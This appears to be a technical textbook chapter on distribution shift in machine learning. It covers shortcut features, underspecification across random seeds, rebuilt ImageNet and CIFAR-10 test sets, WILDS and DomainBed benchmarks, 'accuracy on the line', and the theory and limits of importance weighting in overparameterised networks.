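A network for diagnosing skin lesions came to rely heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) points out that the ink may carry information the photograph lacks, since the doctor examined the patient, in which case the most accurate classifier on such training data would have to use it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a similar problem in detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the training images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model that looks for the tube will miss the patients who still need one.

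Shortcuts also occur in data that researchers have studied for years. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was long the main test of image classifiers. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that models trained on it treat a watermark as a sign of the category "carton". Adding a transparent watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

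### Equal scores, different classifiers

In the spam example, the filter that later fails has the lower error on held-out mail from the training distribution. If the text also matched the label 95% of the time, the text filter and the service filter would both have 5% error, and the held-out mail would not show which one would be wrong 95% of the time after the service changed its customers.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many classifiers with equally good held-out accuracy. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, then determine which one it returns. Their simplest example is an epidemic, where infections at first grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. We can estimate this growth rate from early case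 counts, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. The values $\beta=0.8$ and $D=2$ fit the counts as well as $\beta=0.35$ and $D=20$, since both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day. But the standard epidemic model predicts that about 8% of the population will be infectious at the peak in the first case and about 58% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in neural networks by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images only weakly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

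They also tested the networks on ObjectNet, a crowdsourced set of pictures that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Two networks from the group disagreed on 51% of these pictures on average, compared with 25% of ordinary test images from the same categories. Yet their accuracies on ObjectNet were almost identical, at 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. For that shift, the seed affects which pictures a network gets wrong much more than how many. All fifty networks did badly, so differences between seeds can't explain the low accuracy. (Changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of networks that would tie, so the real spread may be wider.)

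D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the starting weights for the last stage of training. The copies' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The researchers also built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from mostly British data by choosing differently among genetic variants that nearly always occur together. All the predictors did about equally well on British test data, but their ranking there correlated only weakly with their ranking on people the study classed as non-British (a rank correlation of 0.135).

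The problem also appeared in a hundred versions of a language classifier built on the language model BERT. They had similar accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but they differed in how closely their associations of gender with occupation matched US employment figures, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. Choosing the version with the best held-out score won't remove such associations, so a developer who cares about them has to test for them directly.

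### Rebuilding ImageNet

Researchers had tuned models against the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, which raised the suspicion that the published accuracies were inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and kept 10,000 images. They did the same for CIFAR-10, with 2,000 images.

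Every model lost accuracy.

| Model | Test set | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ImageNet model | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet (2012) | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| Best CIFAR-10 model | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| VGG network | CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| Random features (not a deep network) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% |

The drop in ImageNet accuracy was equivalent to about five years of progress. Sampling error can't explain it, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Overuse of the old test sets doesn't fit the pattern well either. If later models had merely adapted to the old images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones, but each point gained on the old test sets corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

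Recht and colleagues think the cause was a small difference in which images were included. Labellers viewed grids of candidate images and picked those that showed a given category. An image's selection frequency was the share of labellers who picked it. The researchers built three versions of the new test set from the same pool, with average selection frequencies of 73%, 85% and 93%, and checked the labels of all three by hand. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first version, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. A choice that most people would consider a detail of data cleaning therefore moved accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks when AlexNet and those with similar accuracy are excluded.

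### Shifts from real use, and methods designed for them

Recht and colleagues tried to avoid a shift, whereas *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets in which the shift comes from the application itself. Four of them illustrate the range.

| Dataset | Task | What differs in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera | Cameras in new places, with other angles, lighting and backgrounds |
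| FMoW | Classify satellite images | Years 2016 to 2018 instead of 2002 to 2013, scored on the worst region |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumour tissue in microscope images | A new hospital, with other staining and imaging |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | A different mix of the genders, religions and races concerned |

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that networks with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals in Camelyon17, a medical dataset, ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. This spread is an example of underspecification, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove it.

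In domain generalisation, the learner gets labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals, and must do well on a source it has never seen. By 2020 there were many methods for this problem. A typical one adds a penalty for using features whose link to the label varies between sources. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing each algorithm's settings. Carefully implemented ERM, which pools the data from all the sources, performed as well as the state of the art on all seven datasets.

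How one chooses settings, such as the strength of a penalty, matters a great deal. Choosing them by accuracy on the unseen source requires labels that a real user wouldn't have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

DomainBed compares methods with each other, so a tie doesn't mean that ERM did well in absolute terms. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) criticises the usual test procedure for starting networks from weights already trained on labelled images and for using only one test source per trial. It recommends training from scratch or starting from weights learned without labels, and using several test sources.

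The specialised methods can help when a spurious correlation is strong enough. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted such correlations in medical data. In the extreme cases, ERM relied on them completely and did worse than chance when they reversed. Some specialised methods beat it there, but still did much worse than ERM did on data without the planted feature.

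### Accuracy on the line

Model rankings often stay stable under distribution shift, as they did in the ImageNet experiment. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the test distribution against its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line".

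They used a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with the number $z$ such that a standard normal variable falls below $z$ with probability $a$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0 and one of 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on another rebuilt test set, and for 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite images. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

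The bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives no reason to expect this, since models could scatter anywhere within the limit it sets. Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple case. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the inputs with label $y$ be normally distributed around $y\mu$ in $d$ dimensions, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each. A linear classifier with weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 is then right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Now let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and change $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. On the probit scale,

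$$z_Q=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,z_P+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta .$$

In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term is of order $1/\sqrt d$. Without that term, all linear classifiers lie on the same line. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 99% falls to about 95%.

The argument requires $\Delta$ to have no connection with $\theta$. An adversary who knows the classifier would point $\Delta$ against it, and the last term would no longer be small. D'Amour and colleagues worked out an example with a simplified neural network whose first layer is random. A small shift aimed at one such network tripled its error but barely affected another with the same error on the training distribution.

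The line is encouraging for ERM under natural shifts like those in these experiments, because raising held-out accuracy will probably raise accuracy after the shift as well.

### Cases where better means worse

If spam filters each sort some share of the mail by the service and the rest by the text, the line they produce can slope up or down.

| Share sorted by service | Accuracy in training | Accuracy if the service matches the label 85% of the time | Accuracy if it matches 5% of the time |
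|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 87.5% | 82.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 95% | 85% | 5% |

After the mild shift, the filters that rely most on the service are still the most accurate, because the service still predicts the label better than the text does. A benchmark with this shift would show accuracy on the line, but anyone who used it to choose a filter for the reversal would pick the least accurate one. The ranking changes only when the service matches the label less than 80% of the time.

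Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line. They conclude that ERM's success on these datasets is weak evidence of robustness to spurious correlations, since the datasets don't contain shifts that make relying on those correlations lower its accuracy. This seems right, but it only criticises using the benchmarks to assess that kind of robustness. A hospital that wants to know how its model will perform with next year's scanner may well face a mild shift, in which case accuracy on the line is useful to it.

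The relation also reverses on some real datasets. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with different seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on the training hospitals were less accurate on the new one. The differences on the training hospitals were small, but a method that forces classifiers to use different features widened them and made the trade-off clear. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the pattern disappeared, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They found inverse relations to some extent on four of five other datasets. On these, stopping training when held-out accuracy peaks can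 discard the version that would have done best after the shift.

Labelling mistakes can have the same effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove that noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features can cause linear classifiers to make large errors after a shift. They also find that this combination can make the correlation negative.

An overall correlation can also hide groups for which it does not hold. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 networks to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, using images from four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. The correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the test images with the lowest possible correlation,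 and found one of 55,000 images (77% of the total) where it was −0.60. The networks that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged area around the heart.

One network can be worse than another on most of the images and still be better overall. For example, if it is 1 point worse on 77% of the images and 10 points better on the remaining 23%, it is about 1.5 points better overall.

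Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked each subset on networks that they hadn't used in the search, which partly addresses the concern that anyone who searches through enough subsets will find a bad one. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficult images or wrong labels don't fully explain the effect. The subsets found by the search made up about half of CivilComments, where the classifiers ranged from BERT to GPT-2, but only 6% of PACS. The search shows that better models do worse on these subsets, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible.

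### What wider training data adds

Most classifiers now start from a model pretrained on a large and varied collection of data. These models usually do better after a shift, perhaps partly because the collection already contained something like the new data. They are also better classifiers in general, and accuracy on the line would predict a gain from that alone.

Miller and colleagues separated the two effects by checking whether pretrained models fell on the same line as models without pretraining. Pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy both before and after the shift. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set and the satellite images, the pretrained models stayed on that line, so the extra data gave no robustness beyond what held-out accuracy predicted. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which would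 help with new cameras on the ground but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

D'Amour and colleagues found that a network pretrained on JFT-300M, a collection of some 300 million images, scored 52.0% on ObjectNet, about twice ResNet-50's 25.9%. The network was also much larger, so we can't credit the data with the whole gain. Size alone doesn't seem to explain such gains either. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers under gradually increasing changes such as bad weather, and larger models lost less accuracy. But in the one model family for which it reports a figure, larger models did slightly worse after the shift when it controlled for accuracy on unshifted images (a partial correlation of −0.36).

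Two recent results suggest that pretraining raises accuracy more reliably than it narrows the gap.

- *Tables of data.* *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined models pretrained on many tables and tested them on predicting childhood lead exposure, credit risk and voting. All of them did worse after a shift. Models pretrained on real tables tended to score higher on the new data than models pretrained in other ways, but their average loss from the shift was no smaller. It was about 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
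- *Satellite images.* *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a benchmark of eight large models for satellite images, tested on new places, sensors and periods. Pretraining on satellite images gave no advantage in robustness over pretraining on ImageNet or over ordinary supervised training. All the models lost roughly 15 to 20 percent.

The content of the extra data matters more than its amount. In ColoredMNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, colour predicts the label in some sources and the opposite label in another. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on sources with the usual link between colour and label, and badly where the link was reversed. The worst result stayed far below the typical one when another source with the usual link was added, but the two became much closer when the added source had the reversed link. A broad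 collection can also contain the same shortcut as a narrow one, and *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* found that large pretrained models also rely on the watermark.

The share of the gain due to wider data varies across these cases. On the satellite images, wider data added nothing beyond the general rise in accuracy. On the coloured digits, adding the right extra source produced most of the gain.

### From tested shifts to the next one

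Suppose a hospital network has tested a tumour classifier at five hospitals that contributed no training data, and its lowest accuracy was 85%. If a sixth hospital is drawn at random from the same population, the chance that the classifier does worse there than at all five others is one in six. With twenty tested hospitals, the chance would be one in 21. A benchmark with many shifts can therefore support a probabilistic claim about typical shifts, but it doesn't limit how low accuracy can fall at an exceptional hospital, where it could be 84% or 50%.

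Even the probability depends on sampling shifts at random from those that users will meet, but researchers chose the shifts in WILDS and DomainBed from those for which they could get labels. The calculation fails altogether for spam, because a spammer who has probed the filter doesn't pick the next shift at random.

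## Weighting examples to match a known test distribution

Sometimes a provider knows how its new data will differ from the old. Suppose 5% of its training mail is business mail, and it has just signed contracts that will raise the share to half. It can give each business message more weight in training, so that business mail makes up half of the weighted sample. This method, called importance weighting, is the classical remedy for distribution shift.

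### Why the weighted average is right on average

Let $w(x,y)=Q(x,y)/P(x,y)$ be the density ratio, which measures how many times more probable an example is in testing than in training. Multiplying each loss by this ratio turns an average over $P$ into an average over $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[w\,\ell]=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\,\ell(h(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}Q(x,y)\,\ell(h(x),y)=L_Q(h).$$

The weighted training error

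$$\hat L_w(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

is therefore an unbiased estimate of the test risk of any fixed classifier, even though every example in it comes from the training distribution. Weighted ERM picks the classifier that minimises it.

When only the proportions of known groups or classes change, each example's weight is its group's share of the test distribution divided by that group's share of the training data (Vogel, Achab and colleagues, 2020, *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization*). If the provider has 950 private and 50 business messages for training, and the two groups are equally common in testing, the weights are $0.5/0.95\approx 0.53$ for private messages and $0.5/0.05=10$ for business messages.

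In the earlier example, filter A misclassifies 1% of private mail and 21% of business mail, and filter B misclassifies 3% of each. On a typical sample of 1000 messages, A makes about 9.5 errors on private mail and 10.5 on business mail. Its plain training error is 2%, but its weighted error is $(9.5\times0.53+10.5\times10)/1000$, or 11%. B's error is 3% with or without the weights, so weighted ERM picks B, whereas plain ERM picked A. The weighted errors are the error rates the two filters will have once half the mail is business mail.

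### What has to hold

The calculation divides by $P(x,y)$, so every example that can occur in testing must also be possible in training. If a tenth of the new mail is Finnish and the training mail is all English, the weighted average covers only the other 90%. For a filter with a 2% error rate on English mail, the weighted average is 1.8%, which is the true error rate only if the filter gets all the Finnish mail right. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that without full overlap, the weighted risk is lower than the true test risk for every classifier if the loss is always positive, as cross-entropy is.

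Fang and colleagues illustrate this with points in four squares, arranged two by two. The training points come from the two squares on the left, and the test points come from all four. Every training point gets the same weight, so weighting changes nothing. A straight boundary classifies every test point correctly if each square on the right has the same label as its neighbour on the left, but only half of them if the labels on the right are swapped. Their solution needs some labelled test examples. It uses those inside the training range to estimate weights, and trains directly on those outside it. With one labelled test example per square, it did well in both cases.

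The provider also has to know the ratio. A contract may state group proportions, but the ratio for photographs or free text has to be estimated from samples. Fang and colleagues know of no unbiased way to estimate it, so the weighted average is no longer unbiased either, although it can still converge to the right value as the data grow. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) splits the resulting error into a bias from wrong weights and a random fluctuation. More training data shrink the fluctuation, but the bias stays until the weights improve. With neural networks, estimating the ratio for images is circular, because it requires good features, which come from the network that the weights are supposed to train. One earlier method alternates between estimating the weights and training the network.

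Finally, a provider with only unlabelled test mail can't estimate $Q(x,y)$, so it uses the ratio of the inputs, $Q(x)/P(x)$. The full ratio is

$$\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\cdot\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x)},$$

and the last factor is always 1 only under covariate shift. Group weights depend on a parallel assumption, that the distribution within each group stays the same.

### The cost in variance

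In the provider's weighted average, 50 business messages carry as much weight as 950 private ones. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{950\times0.53^2+50\times10^2}\approx 190 .$$

If the losses vary about equally in the two groups, the weighted average of 1,000 messages is as noisy as an unweighted average of 190 messages.

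Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) turned this into a guarantee in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. Suppose the weights are exact and never exceed $B$, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then for a fixed classifier, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_Q(h)\le \hat L_w(h)+\frac{2B\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The important quantity is the second moment of the ratio, $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$. It equals 1 when the two distributions are the same and 5.26 for the provider. Dividing 1,000 by 5.26 gives the effective sample size again. At 95% confidence, the provider's margin is 20 percentage points, compared with 8 from the same formula when all weights are 1. For a class of $M$ filters, $\ln(M/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$.

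Cortes and colleagues also show that the dependence on the second moment is unavoidable. If the class includes a classifier that is always wrong and the sample size meets a mild condition, then with a fixed positive probability, some classifier's weighted error differs from its test risk by at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]-1)/4n}$.

Weights can also be unbounded. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with the same mean in training and testing, but a standard deviation of 1 in training and 10 in testing. The training inputs come from the middle of the test distribution, and the most extreme of $n$ training inputs gets a weight that grows almost in proportion to $n$, so a few outliers determine which classifier is chosen. The second moment of the weights is finite only if the ratio of the training standard deviation to the test one is more than about 0.71. When it is finite, Cortes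 and colleagues still prove a guarantee, but the margin shrinks as $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. In their simulations with mixtures of normal distributions, weighted ERM learned quickly at a ratio of 0.75, but at a ratio of 0.3 its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples.

People often cap large weights, which reduces variance but adds some bias. In the simulation with the ratio of 0.75, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, at which point it made the classifier worse. Grouping the weights into bands and replacing each weight with its band's average worked better than using the exact weights.

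### Same data, opposite results

Whether weighting helps can depend on facts that are not in the data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show this with two tasks (Examples 7 and 8 in their impossibility paper). As in the earlier threshold example, the first 97% of the training inputs have label 1, the next 2% have label 0 and the last 1% have label 1. But here the test inputs are spread evenly over the whole last stretch, not just the gaps between training inputs.

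ERM again places the cut after the first 97% and gives every test input label 0. The density ratio of the inputs is 100 in the last stretch and 0 elsewhere, so weighted ERM counts only the training examples in that stretch. Those examples all have label 1, so weighted ERM moves the cut to the far right.

| Task | Label of the test inputs | Test error of ERM | Test error of weighted ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
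| Example 7 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Example 8 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

A learner sees the same labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs in Examples 7 and 8, but covariate shift holds only in Example 7. In Example 8, inputs in the last stretch have label 1 in training and label 0 in testing. No weights, including the ratio of the test input distribution to the training input distribution, can correct for this, because the training distribution never pairs these inputs with label 0.

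Example 8 does not meet the method's conditions, so it does not contradict the derivation. But it shows that anyone who uses weighting is assuming covariate shift, and that if this assumption is false, weighting can do much worse than plain ERM.

In the earlier example, where test inputs fell only in the gaps, covariate shift held in both worlds but overlap failed. Giving each test position a tiny probability in training would restore overlap, but the weights at those positions would be enormous.

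### Weights that fade during training

Weights matter when a model cannot fit every training example. A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights influence where. If the true relationship is a line, ERM already converges to it under covariate shift, and weights only add noise. An interpolating model is large enough to fit every training example, and when every loss is zero, the weighted average is zero for any choice of weights.

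In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that the weights' influence does fade in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings were indistinguishable from no weighting. For each of the 17 weightings, they took the majority vote of nine networks as its label for a test image. On an average image, 82% of the weightings gave the same label. Among networks with the same weighting but different random seeds, 78% agreed.

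The effect of the example weights also faded when BERT was trained to recognise paraphrases, but for the more extreme weights this took more than 100 passes through the training data. People usually train BERT on such a task for three or four passes, so many would stop while the weights still mattered. Weight decay and batch normalisation (a rescaling of a network's internal signals) preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

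### Why every weighting ends at the same place

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) gave a general explanation in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They define generalised reweighting as any method that, at each training step $t$, gives example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$, which may change between steps, and updates the model to reduce the weighted average loss. The definition covers ERM, importance weighting, and methods such as group DRO that raise the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

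The linear case has a short proof. Let the model predict $\theta\cdot x$, with at least as many parameters as there are training examples, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(\theta\cdot x-y)^2$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i .$$

1. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The weights change the coefficients of the combination and nothing else, so $\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}$ always lies in the span of the training inputs.
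2. Suppose two weighting schemes start from the same point and both reach zero training loss, one at $\theta$ and the other at $\theta'$. Their difference $u=\theta-\theta'$ also lies in the span.
3. Both solutions fit every example, so $u\cdot x_i=y_i-y_i=0$ for every $i$.
4. A vector that is perpendicular to all the training inputs is perpendicular to every combination of them, including itself. So $u=0$, and the two schemes end at the same parameters.

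For example, suppose training starts from zero on the inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, with labels $1$ and $-1$. Many parameter vectors fit both examples, including $(1,-1,0)$ and $(0,-2,1)$. Only $(1,-1,0)$ is a linear combination of the inputs, so training ends there even if the second example has a hundred times the weight of the first. The larger weight only makes the model fit the second example sooner.

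The theorem assumes that the training inputs are linearly independent, which ensures that, for any set of labels, some parameters fit them. Zhai and colleagues also prove that training reaches zero loss if the learning rate is small enough and every example's weight converges to a positive value.

In a test of the result, a linear model with 784 parameters was trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached zero training loss, and the distances between their parameter vectors shrank to zero.

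Classification with the logistic loss needs a different argument because the loss never reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing. Let an example's margin $z$ be its score multiplied by its label, $+1$ or $-1$, so that a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. For large $z$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-z}$. Since $10e^{-z}=e^{-(z-2.3)}$, multiplying an example's weight by ten is equivalent to lowering its margin by 2.3. Training drives all the margins towards infinity, so a difference of 2.3 eventually becomes negligible. The direction of the parameters converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved this for fixed weights in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and Zhai and colleagues extended it to weights that change during training and converge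 to positive values.

### Wide networks and light penalties

The parameters of a very wide, suitably initialised neural network barely change during training, so its output is almost a linear function of them. The gradients of the output at the start of training then take the place of the inputs $x_i$ in the proof. Zhai and colleagues show that, with the squared loss, the difference between the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network on any test input of bounded size shrinks to zero as the width grows.

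Penalising the distance the parameters travel makes the end point depend on the example weights, but the effect is small unless the penalty is strong enough to visibly worsen the training fit. If the regularised network's training loss stays below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$, plus a term that vanishes as the network gets wider. In the six-image experiment, the three methods still ended at the same point with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, they ended at different points, and none of them fitted the training images fully.

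### Losses with heavier tails

The argument for the logistic loss depends on its exponential tail. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replace the tail with a polynomial one, so that the loss falls like $1/z^\alpha$ for large margins. If $\alpha=1$, a weight of ten gives $10/z=1/(z/10)$, which amounts to dividing the margin by ten. That still matters however large the margins become. For linear models on data that a linear boundary can separate, they prove that gradient descent converges to the direction $\theta$ of length 1 that minimises

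$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{w_i}{(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)^\alpha}$$

among those that classify every training example correctly. The end point now depends on the weights.

They also prove that this can lower the test error. Suppose the examples of each class form a cluster, the dimension is much larger than the sample size, one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other, and the test distribution is balanced. Under their conditions, the test error of the weighted polynomial loss tends to zero, while that of the maximum-margin classifier is at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough. But the rare class needs a weight of order $\tau^3$, whereas the density ratio gives only $\tau$. At an imbalance of 10 to 1, that is about 1,000 instead of 10. With such weights, the loss no longer estimates the test risk, which was the original reason for weighting. The weights instead balance the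 two classes' influence on the parameters during training.

Wang and colleagues tested networks on two tasks with balanced test sets. One was to recognise hair colour in 3,255 celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, where the smallest of four groups had 33 pictures. The other was to tell cats from dogs after training with ten times as many cats as dogs. All the networks in the table fitted their training data perfectly.

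| Weights | Hair colour, cross-entropy | Hair colour, polynomial loss | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Density ratio | 79.3% | 80.7% | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Density ratio raised to a power | 78.7% | 82.7% | 57.4% | 63.0% |

Both kinds of weight improved accuracy with the polynomial loss, but neither did with cross-entropy. On cats and dogs, however, the polynomial loss with ordinary weights only matched unweighted cross-entropy, and the gain over ERM came from the exaggerated weights. The theory covers only linear models, and for networks the exponent is another setting to tune.

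### Stopping early

The theorem of Zhai and colleagues applies to the end of training, but training can be stopped earlier. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights, it learned all these distinctions together by about step 70.

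They explain the order with a simplified model in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the table of training labels. If the common classes have $R$ times as many examples, their distinction is about $\sqrt R$ times as strong, so at a ratio of 10 to 1 the model learns it about three times as fast. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make the speeds equal. If training stops at step 70, the two methods give different classifiers, although both would have converged to the same one.

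In Wang and colleagues' experiments, early stopping raised the accuracy of cross-entropy with density-ratio weights from 79.3% to 84.9% on hair colour, and from 57.8% to 62.5% on cats and dogs. They don't report results for early stopping without weights, so the weights may be only partly responsible for the higher accuracies. They also chose the stopping point by weighted accuracy on held-out data, which again requires knowing the test distribution. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but point to DomainBed and WILDS, where such methods did not significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping.

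### Discarding examples

Subsampling removes examples from the common groups until all groups are equally large. On average it favours the rare groups just as weighting does, but the proof above doesn't cover it. A discarded example has weight zero throughout training, so the model never has to fit it, and training ends at a solution for a smaller sample. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling a class did change their networks' predictions, and that weighting the loss did not undo the change.

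On the hair-colour task, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the group where each network did worst. It was 43.1% for cross-entropy with or without weights, 53.3% for their tuned polynomial loss, and 72.1% with subsampling. The last figure has a standard error of 8.6 points, as expected when balancing the groups leaves 132 of the 3,255 photographs. On the cats and dogs task, subsampling didn't help (58.5%, against 60.5% for plain cross-entropy).

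If the mail provider subsampled, it would throw away 900 private messages and train on 100, whereas weighting gives an effective sample size of 190. Subsampling therefore wastes data when the model is small enough for weighting to work, but it can still have an effect when the model is too large for that.

### Networks that learn features

The proof for wide networks relies on parameters that barely change during training, but in practical networks the parameters often change a lot and the network learns new features. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to such networks. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model does train its features, and it reaches the same fit to the training labels with or without weights. But it replaces the features of each training example with a freely adjustable vector, so it can't process new inputs, and equal training fits don't imply equal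 test predictions. The best evidence for ordinary networks is therefore experimental. In Byrd and Lipton's tests, the effect of weighting faded in convolutional networks and BERT but persisted in a residual network with batch normalisation after 1,000 passes through the training data.

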